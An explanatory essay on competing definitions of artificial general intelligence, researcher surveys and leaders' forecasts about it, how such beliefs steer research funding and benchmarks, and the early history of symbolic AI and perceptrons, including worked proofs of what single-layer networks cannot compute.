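# What technologists believe artificial general intelligence requires, and how those beliefs shape research

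## What AGI means and how beliefs about it can steer research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a human can. The name distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. Practitioners, the people who build or research AI in companies and universities, disagree about what AGI would require and how soon it could exist, and a few say it already exists. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, points out that the biggest technology companies and governments base important decisions on their expectations of AGI, while AI researchers still argue about whether the term is coherent.

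These expectations affect research because each implies a view of what today's systems lack. A practitioner who thinks they lack only size will ask for more computers, while one who thinks they lack an inner model of how the physical world behaves will ask for different data and probably different colleagues. Nobody can prove such a view in advance, and no laboratory has the resources to pursue all of them at once.

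### The main methods and terms

Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and symbols that people write. A symbolic program for doctors might contain a rule that certain symptoms together suggest a certain infection, and a procedure for chaining such rules. Its makers can read every step, but they also have to write down all the knowledge the program needs.

A neural network consists of many simple connected units rather than hand-written rules of this kind. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from other units, weighted by the strength of each connection, and passes on a result. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and slightly adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. Practitioners call these strengths parameters, and the largest networks have many billions of them.

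A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer splits text into small pieces and calculates how much weight to give each of the other pieces when interpreting a given one. During training, it can do this for a whole passage at once, which suits chips that run many calculations in parallel.

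Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data, usually the next piece of a text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks this task is special. He told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that predicting the next word well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task and receives a reward if it succeeds, for example if its code passes a set of tests. The training procedure then makes the successful behaviour more likely.

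A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. An AI winter is a period when interest in AI and funding for it fell after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised.

### Three definitions applied to one system

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an LLM that can also operate a computer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Whether he is right depends heavily on the definition of AGI.

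The best-known definition comes from OpenAI, whose charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) splits this into two conditions: the system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing each action. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry a business workflow through many steps. Astra therefore seems to fall short of the charter's definition because it does not complete long jobs dependably. It is harder to say how far short, because these scores count tasks passed and do not compare the model with office workers, who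 might score above or below 41% on AutomationBench. Outside tests give some reason for caution. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra level with its predecessor on a general index and ranked it below its predecessor on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) propose a scale instead of a single threshold. They grade systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill) and on generality (how wide a range of non-physical tasks it can do that well). The range has to include learning new skills. Level 1, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Level 2, "Competent", means at least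 the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 the 90th and Level 4 the 99th, while a Level 5 system outperforms everyone. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. Morris and colleagues think Level 2 matches many earlier ideas of AGI, and they place the charter's threshold two levels higher, at Level 4.

Astra is hard to place on this scale. Its 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, would presumably beat nearly any skilled adult, but its level depends on the breadth of its weaker results. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Level 1 and deliberately set no list of tasks and no pass mark. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, a later group at the company, named ten mental faculties to test and found large gaps in the existing tests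 of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Under this definition, the first thing missing is adequate measurement, so there is no firm answer yet to how near AGI is. Burnell and colleagues also changed the comparison group from skilled adults to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, which is a lower bar on any task that takes special training.

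A third definition is based on how well a system learns, rather than how much it can already do. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs benchmarks inspired by the researcher François Chollet's account of intelligence, defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that preserves its internal reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

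By this measure, Astra looks very near to AGI, at least inside the test. ARC Prize still does not claim that it is AGI, since the test environments are closed and follow fixed rules, and the foundation believes a future AGI should also solve them under the standard conditions. Astra may still need better control over what it remembers, or the ability to cope with open-ended situations. ARC Prize also measures efficiency by counting moves within a game, which leaves out what the system took in beforehand. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, says a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet first.

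The definition a laboratory chooses therefore affects its day-to-day work. The charter's definition gives it reason to train models on office workflows, the DeepMind scale to build tests of neglected faculties, and the learning definition to work on memory and learning from less data.

### A term that moves

OpenAI has used more than one definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops the reference to work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of a third definition, in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which AGI would arrive when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

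Part of the confusion comes from treating generality and level of intelligence as the same thing. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but clumsy. Because those LLMs were general, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Morris and colleagues reply that generality without reliable performance is not enough. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in machines or people, because different problems call for different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. She calls AGI a marketing slogan in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024).

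In the same article, Mitchell observes that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when robots kept struggling to handle objects. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car, but definitions have since shrunk towards what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. If Mitchell is right, definitions guide research, but researchers also narrow their definitions to fit what has proved feasible.

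### How a promise changes what gets built

Scholars who study this kind of influence call their field the sociology of expectations. Their central idea is that a forecast about a technology can help bring it about. When someone promises that a method will lead to a valuable machine, the promise attracts money and people. The laboratory then has to show progress before the next round of funding, suppliers and rivals plan around the promised date, and staff build careers on the method. Whether or not the promise is true, the laboratory becomes committed to a method that was once one option among several, and the other options get less attention.

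In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) applies the term "deep hype" to AGI, meaning a promise of civilisational change set so far ahead that nobody can check it now. He argues that vagueness helps such promises survive. A narrowly defined product such as insulin either works or fails in public, while the backers of a broad promise can rename or postpone it after a disappointment.

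His argument explains well why a badly defined goal could keep attracting investors, but it is less convincing on how much the promises achieved. The paper is theoretical and draws on statements by AGI's leading promoters. It also treats AGI as technically infeasible, which fits less well with Astra's results. Investors may also have paid because the systems kept improving. Distinguishing the two explanations requires examining the specific ways a belief could affect research.

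Beliefs about AGI steer research most visibly through the use of computers. According to Fried, OpenAI told reporters that it trained Astra in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 graphics processors (the chips that train neural networks) at one site in Texas. Researchers cannot test anything else on those processors during the run. The people who decide what goes into such a run therefore also decide which ideas are tested at full scale, and an idea tested only at small scale may look worse than it is.

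Beliefs about AGI also shape research by affecting which researchers are respected and hired. Ben Goertzel, an early promoter of AGI, recalls that in the AI winter of the 1990s people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research as the term AGI spread, told Scientific American that it divided her colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on narrow problems, some of which later helped the whole field. Such beliefs can also affect which teams a company keeps. OpenAI shut its robotics division in 2021, and Morris and colleagues take this as a sign that "economically valuable work" in the company's charter does not include physical work. The closure alone does not show whether OpenAI held that belief before it decided to shut the division.

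Benchmarks steer research because developers work on what other people score. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), for example, proposes replacing AGI as a goal with the speed and efficiency of learning important new skills. A field that accepted this proposal would stop rewarding long checklists of human abilities. Developers also push back against tests. In July 2026 OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, which objected to the official test conditions for Astra's predecessor. One setting let the model retain its reasoning, and the other let it condense long conversations. By September ARC Prize had decided to report results both with and without such features. The disagreement concerns whether an AGI should manage its own memory unaided.

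Finally, beliefs about AGI can steer research through what laboratories tell their funders. If a laboratory has promised its backers AGI, defined as $100 billion in profits, it has a reason to build products that sell, whereas promising a machine that learns as a child does would commit it to different research.

### Reading belief from the record

Showing that a belief steered research requires knowing what people believed, and public statements are poor evidence of that, as Astra's launch illustrates. Days before the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that nobody had properly defined AGI and dismissed the term as marketing language with no real relevance. Brockman then welcomed people to the AGI era. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract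 and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Business Standard notes that the launch materials made no formal claim of AGI.

Brockman may well be sincere, but he was selling a product and could have said the same thing without believing it. Commercial interest can also affect which figures a company publishes. Live Science relays a report that a draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the final page gave 99.9%. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's own results, for different settings of how long the model reasons, so OpenAI most likely chose the more flattering one. Critics have stakes too, since a researcher who has spent twenty years on a rival method, or raised money for it, gains when the dominant method disappoints.

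Expensive choices are better evidence of belief than statements are, because people rarely spend heavily on an idea they think is wrong. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) concedes that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looks weird, and attributes it to a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". The purchase is better evidence than his explanation, but it fits several beliefs: that larger models will reach AGI, that customers will want more of the existing ones, or that rivals will buy the chips if OpenAI does not. OpenAI's charter also commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Keeping that promise would be far stronger evidence than making it, because OpenAI would have to give up the race.

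Private documents, such as internal memos and emails released through lawsuits or archives, show what people say when they are not addressing customers. They also need careful reading, because colleagues try to persuade one another and a party to a lawsuit releases what helps its case. Anonymous surveys remove the reward for sounding bold or cautious in public. But respondents have nothing at stake in their answers, those who reply may differ from those who do not, and if a survey leaves AGI undefined, respondents will answer using different definitions.

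It helps to know the date of each of these. A belief written down before the results came in could have guided the decision, but one that first appears in an interview ten years later may be a justification for it.

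## What practitioners say AGI requires and when they expect it

Most AI researchers who answer surveys doubt that making today's systems bigger will be enough for AGI. The heads of the labs that train the most capable models usually sound more hopeful and give earlier dates. The two groups differ partly because they mean different things by AGI, and the surveys probably reach too few people who work in those labs.

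### Whether scaling is enough

Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters. The scaling hypothesis is the belief that scaling known methods, with modest changes, is enough to reach AGI. The best-known evidence that researchers doubt it comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey was part of a report on the state of the field, for which Francesca Rossi of IBM, then AAAI's president, brought together 24 experienced researchers. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses from the wider community. Of these respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling existing approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to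 produce AGI.

The Decoder's headline mentions only language models, but the question covered current AI approaches in general, so the respondents were more pessimistic in that respect than the headline suggests. They may also have been less pessimistic than it suggests, because the question was only about scaling up. Someone who thinks LLMs need a better form of memory could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI to be closely based on today's models. The 76% is therefore good evidence that researchers reject pure scaling, but weaker evidence that they reject the scaling hypothesis, which allows for modest changes.

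The figure also probably reflects far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose the gap between AI's public image and reality, and 31% chose embodied AI (AI with a body that acts in the physical world). If the AGI theme drew a similar share, roughly 150 to 260 people answered the question. They would also be people with a particular interest in AGI, whether as enthusiasts or sceptics.

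Other answers suggest what these researchers would add. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. This is surprising when neural networks dominate the field, but the figure is hard to interpret because there is no obvious way to measure what percentage of a system is symbolic. One respondent might consider an LLM that writes and runs a short program to check its arithmetic half symbolic, while another might consider it purely neural. Only 23.7% of the same group said that a process must use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning, so many of them may have wanted steps that a person can check rather than a return to hand-written rules.

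Among the smaller group who answered on embodied AI, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but only 20% called robots essential for such work and another 52% called them useful. According to The Decoder, the panel members also said that current systems plan badly over long periods, cannot keep learning after training, and lack anything like a person's structured memory of past events. The panel also saw gaps in these systems' understanding of cause and effect.

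Rossi's own answer is to combine methods. Brodsky's *Beyond big models* quotes her example of a language model that proposes an answer and a symbolic component that checks whether the answer makes logical sense. IBM, which employs Rossi and published the article, runs a research project on this kind of hybrid. Her view may well be right, but it favours the work her employer has chosen, just as the scaling hypothesis favours companies that already own many chips.

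An older survey suggests that researchers misjudge one another on this subject. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) whether scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed, but respondents had guessed on average that 47% would. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the 17% is a poor guide to current opinion. The misjudgement is more interesting because it could affect what people choose to research. If a student choosing a thesis topic overestimates how much future reviewers and employers believe in scaling, she may drop another idea that most of them would have welcomed.

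The most recent and smallest survey is by Cybernews, an online publication, which questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026, a month after Astra's release. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. Comparing these results with the 76% doesn't show that researchers have become more confident in current methods, because "current methods" can include improvements that "scaling up" leaves out, and the two surveys reached different people. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 52.4% would be about ten percentage points.

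### When researchers expect AGI

The longest record of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five major conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The survey asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", the term it used instead of AGI.

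The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a standing panel on AI. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the institute asks for specific, quantified predictions and measures their accuracy over time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers from April and May 2026.

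The definitions in these surveys differ a great deal, and so do the answers.

| Survey | Date of survey | What the machines must be able to do | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median year 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
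| Cybernews | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including tasks outside the original training | 66% say it exists already or will within five years |

The first two rows come from the same survey but seem inconsistent. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person could presumably do every job, yet the second date is 56 years later than the first. According to Portfolio.hu, the organisers do not know why the gap is so large, but think that the different definitions and ways of asking explain part of it. Perhaps respondents considered "every task" in the abstract, but when asked about "every occupation" thought of nurses, judges and plumbers, and of how slowly such work changes. Any date quoted from this survey needs the exact question beside it.

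The institute's experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median year of 2050 assumes this will happen. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median year gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so their even-odds date is later than 2050. The calculation is rough because each median comes from a separate set of answers. Superforecasters gave 2047, on the same condition.

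The AI Impacts respondents gave an earlier date for what looks like a harder achievement. Their definition includes physical tasks, such as fitting a boiler, which the institute's leaves out. They also answered more than a year earlier, before many of the advances of 2025 and 2026. This suggests that forecasts can depend as much on who answers and how the question describes the machine as on how hard the machine would be to build.

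Change within one series is more informative, since the question stays roughly the same. In the AI Impacts surveys, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in that interval. New respondents may account for some of the change, but it looks as if many researchers changed their forecasts because of what they saw a product do. Results probably shaped beliefs in this case, which complicates any account in which beliefs come before results.

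The dates may still be too late. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) notes that recent benchmark results suggest its own median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a serious reason to doubt the 2050 date, but it doesn't show how much earlier the date should be. An expert can be far too cautious about next year's mathematics scores and still be right that dependable work across every profession is decades away. Astra scores far higher in mathematics than on business workflows, which fits that pattern.

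About 68 of the 103 Cybernews respondents thought that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, and about 54 thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 must have held both views. A few of them may believe that the breakthrough has already happened. The rest presumably expect it soon, perhaps because they think AI systems will speed up the research. People can therefore doubt that scaling current methods will produce AGI and still expect it before 2032.

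Some social scientists object to asking researchers when AGI will arrive. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that forecasting surveys treat researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future, and so hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In their own survey of 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither.

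Their question avoids false precision, but the survey did not define AGI or set a time limit, so people who expect it in 2030 and people who expect it in 2400 could both agree. The survey is mainly useful for showing that a large minority of researchers either reject the idea or won't commit themselves, which a median date would not show. The response rate was 7.6%, and O'Donovan and colleagues warn that respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

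### What company leaders forecast

Several leaders' forecasts are cautious or vague when read closely, even though they sound more definite than the surveys. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view" (Fortune, 2025). The statement gives no date, and such systems could appear long before AGI does. He also called AGI a weakly defined term and described it as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields.

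In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", which he said "could come as early as 2026". Such a system would, among other things, be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. That standard is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, which makes the date bolder. Amodei also wrote that powerful AI could take much longer, but people who quote him tend to leave this out.

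Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains the Grok models, made a less careful forecast in 2024, projecting AI "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, reminded readers of the forecast in Fortune in February 2025. The date passed without general agreement that such a system existed, and AI developers were still arguing about Astra nine months later. Musk had not named a test that would settle the matter, so he could perhaps point to one on which a model had beaten everyone.

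Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at Stanford University in March 2024 that if AGI means passing any test that people take, AI would probably do well on all of them within five years. He said the date was harder to give on other definitions. Defining AGI by tests makes his forecast easier to check than Altman's or Musk's, but passing tests is also much easier than doing the jobs the tests are for.

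Brodsky names Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as leaders who suggest that scaling neural networks could bring AGI within reach. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a scale and tests that are more exacting than that summary implies. Brockman made the boldest claim of all at Astra's launch, but he was describing the present rather than forecasting, and he offered no test that could prove him wrong.

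### Why the groups disagree

Much of the disagreement between Brockman and a researcher who expects AGI in 2050 comes from how they define it. The institute asks its panel about a machine that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, which Astra plainly does not do. Under the looser Cybernews definition, 22.3% of the researchers agreed with Brockman that AGI exists, a much larger minority than one would expect from the well-known 76% figure.

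Some disagreement would remain, because people choose where to work partly according to what they believe. A researcher who thinks scale will lead to AGI has a much stronger reason to join a company with a hundred thousand chips than one who thinks the answer lies in studying infants. Over time, each workplace fills with people who agree with its plan. Surveys then sample these workplaces unevenly. The AI Impacts organisers think their sample probably includes too few staff from frontier labs, because they find respondents through conferences where these labs publish less and less. The "corporate" category in the AAAI survey doesn't solve this, since it can include researchers at firms that have never trained a frontier model.

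Staff at frontier labs also see new models before anyone else. If progress is fast, this gives them good grounds for predicting earlier dates, and the institute's finding about its own experts fits the idea that outsiders lag behind. But early access puts insiders ahead by perhaps several months, which cannot explain a difference of twenty years. Insiders also see failures that never reach the public. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research on other technologies which found that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people one step further away, and they believe their own survey supports this for AI. Their evidence is rather indirect, however, because they compared researchers with the public and with the general debate, and did not survey the executives who dominate that debate.

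Leaders have a financial motive to name early dates. Fortune observed in 2025 that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and the energy to run it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the promise of imminent AGI tilts many other debates about AI in favour of the companies making it. But these leaders chose their work before it made them rich, and a company's financial interest does not necessarily determine what its researchers think. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what worried them most about AI, and 7% of those in firms named hype, against 4% of the others. The difference is small, but if financial interest determined their views, those in firms would probably have named hype less often than the others.

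A deeper disagreement is about how technology changes the world. Some people expect AI to spread as electricity did, with firms, schools and courts taking decades to adjust. Others expect abrupt change once machines can do most intellectual work, including research on better machines. O'Donovan and colleagues place most researchers closer to the first view, which they call treating AI as "normal technology". They note that only 3% named existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) as their greatest worry.

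The AI Impacts survey gives reason to doubt that reading. Respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and few people would put the chance that high for a normal technology. The two results do not contradict each other, because a person can worry most about fraud next year and still think catastrophe fairly likely in the long run.

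These general outlooks correlate with beliefs about AGI. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Only 2% named hype as their main worry, compared with 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. The survey cannot show which belief came first. Researchers might favour speed because they expect AGI, or they might find AGI easy to believe in because they already enjoy working quickly.

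Surveys also count every respondent equally, although Altman, who can commit a hundred thousand chips to scaling, has far more influence over research than a professor who doubts scaling. Many researchers seem to resent this imbalance. In the AAAI report's chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, 79% of those who answered disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality, and 74% said that hype drives the directions of research. These respondents had chosen to answer questions about exaggeration, and the chapter warns about this bias. Still, O'Donovan and colleagues found in their much larger sample that a majority thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

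## Symbols against neural networks, 1956 to 1974

The argument over whether current methods are enough for general intelligence is almost as old as AI. In August 1955 John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, with Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, proposed a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College the following summer, which the Rockefeller Foundation paid for. The four wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), they thought that "a significant advance" was possible on at least one of these problems if a well-chosen group worked on it for a summer.

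The proposal gave the field its name and its goals. Over the next few years researchers split over the method.

### What each camp thought a machine needed

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked together at the RAND Corporation and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, believed that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. McCarthy and Minsky came to share this approach. In 1976 Newell and Simon wrote that a physical symbol system (a machine that builds and changes structures made of symbols) has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything with general intelligence must be such a system, and that a large enough system can become intelligent if it is organised in the right way. They also thought such a system solves problems by heuristic search, which means trying possible solutions and using rules of thumb to decide which to pursue.

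They published this formulation twenty years after Dartmouth, so they may have tidied it in hindsight. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes earlier statements that are better evidence of what guided the work. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, editors of the leading collection of AI papers, wrote that intelligent performance was hard enough to achieve without "starting from scratch", so symbolic researchers built in as much as they could. In 1968 Minsky wrote that his group had agreed to "set aside the problem of acquiring knowledge" until it better understood how to represent and use knowledge.

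In 1960 McCarthy developed the programming language LISP, which suited this belief because it made symbolic expressions, including programs themselves, much easier to rearrange. LISP stores each item of a list together with the address of the next item, so a program can insert a new item by changing a few addresses. With ordinary storage, the program would have to move everything that follows.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, started from learning instead. He wanted to understand how a brain-like network could learn to recognise things from experience, and he rejected the method of describing intelligent behaviour and then writing a program to reproduce it. He admitted in 1962 that the symbolic approach had advanced faster because its mathematics was ready, while his own approach still lacked many of the tools it needed.

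### Forecasts and headlines

Simon made his best-known forecasts at an operations research meeting in 1957 and published them with Newell the next year, as Simon (1998) recalled in an email. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. No computer beat a reigning chess champion in a match until 1997. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the evidence he gave: one program designed small electric motors, another played a fair game of checkers, and a computer in Illinois composed music. Simon was extrapolating from a few programs that each did one job. In 1960 he went further and wrote that machines would be able to replace people in every function in organisations in "much less than 25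 years".

Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research, which sponsored his perceptron, presented the machine to the press in Washington in July 1958. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the much more modest demonstration, a computer simulating a perceptron classified 100 squares by whether each was on the left or right of its field of view, and got 97 right. Olazaran points out that it could not have distinguished squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared at random on either side, because it grouped images by how much they overlapped and not by their shape.

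Rosenblatt later blamed the newspapers, one of which had run the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". That is only partly fair, since he himself called the perceptron the first machine capable of original ideas in 1959. But his technical writing was much more careful. His 1962 book lists fifteen unsolved problems, and he called two of them, separating a figure from its background and forming abstract concepts, the "most baffling impediments" to progress.

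### What one unit cannot do

The first purpose-built perceptron, the Mark 1, had 400 light sensors in a 20 by 20 grid, which Rosenblatt called a retina. Fixed connections ran from the sensors to 512 association units, each receiving signals from at most 40 sensors. Connections with adjustable weights, or strengths, ran from the association units to eight output units. An output unit fired if the weighted sum of its signals exceeded a threshold. The training procedure raised the weights of the active connections if the unit failed to fire when it should have, and lowered them if it fired when it should not have.

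Rosenblatt claimed that if some setting of the weights can perform a task, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. Minsky did not believe this at first, but it turned out to be correct, and he began to worry about the tasks that no setting of the weights can perform.

The simplest of these is "exclusive or", in which a unit must fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the inputs x1 and x2, each 1 when on and 0 when off, the weights w1 and w2, and the threshold t. The unit fires when w1x1 + w2x2 > t. The four possible inputs give four conditions:

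- With both inputs off, the unit must stay silent, so t ≥ 0.
- With only the first input on, it must fire, so w1 > t.
- With only the second input on, it must fire, so w2 > t.
- With both inputs on, it must stay silent, so w1 + w2 ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, and therefore w1 + w2 > t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights will work, however long the training lasts. (The first condition is essential. With both weights at −1 and a threshold of −1.5, a unit meets the other three, but it also fires when both inputs are off.)

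One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. Suppose also that each input connects directly to the output unit with a weight of 1, and that the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The output unit then fires when only one input is on, because the total is 1, but not when both are on, because the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

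Neural network researchers knew this by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins used the exclusive-or function as an example in a review of the field. They did not know how to train the hidden units. The trainer knows what the output unit should have done, but not what each hidden unit should have done, and so cannot tell which of the earlier weights to change.

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

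In 1963 the mathematician Seymour Papert joined Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the two set out to determine exactly what perceptrons could do. Their motives were partly mathematical, but Papert later also acknowledged "some hostility" behind the work, and wrote that he and Minsky had thought money and effort were being wasted on misleading uses of neural networks.

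Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. Its central results concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights, in which each association unit receives input from only a small part of the retina. Minsky and Papert needed this limit on each unit's input to develop a theory, because a unit connected to the whole retina could do the entire task itself.

One task Minsky and Papert studied was parity, deciding whether the number of active points is odd or even, which for two points is the same as exclusive or. They proved that computing parity requires at least one association unit to see the entire retina. Another task was connectedness, deciding whether all the active points belong to a single object. For this task, the number of points that some unit must see grows without limit as the retina grows, and is already many hundreds on a 100 by 100 grid.

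They gave a separate proof for units that each take input from only a small circle. Three long horizontal lines, one above another, illustrate the idea. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. The figure is in one piece if the strokes join the middle line to different lines; otherwise, the top or bottom line is left separate.

When both strokes are at the top, the figure is in two pieces, so the perceptron's total must be at or below its threshold. Moving either stroke down alone connects the figure, so each of these moves must raise the total above the threshold. No unit receives input from both ends, so moving both strokes down adds the two increases together. The total is then above the threshold, even though the figure is in two pieces again. The perceptron fails for much the same reason that a single unit fails at exclusive or.

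Minsky and Papert also showed that an ordinary computer program could do both tasks with simple methods, and that it needed very little memory to test for connectedness. This made the symbolic approach look like the obvious alternative.

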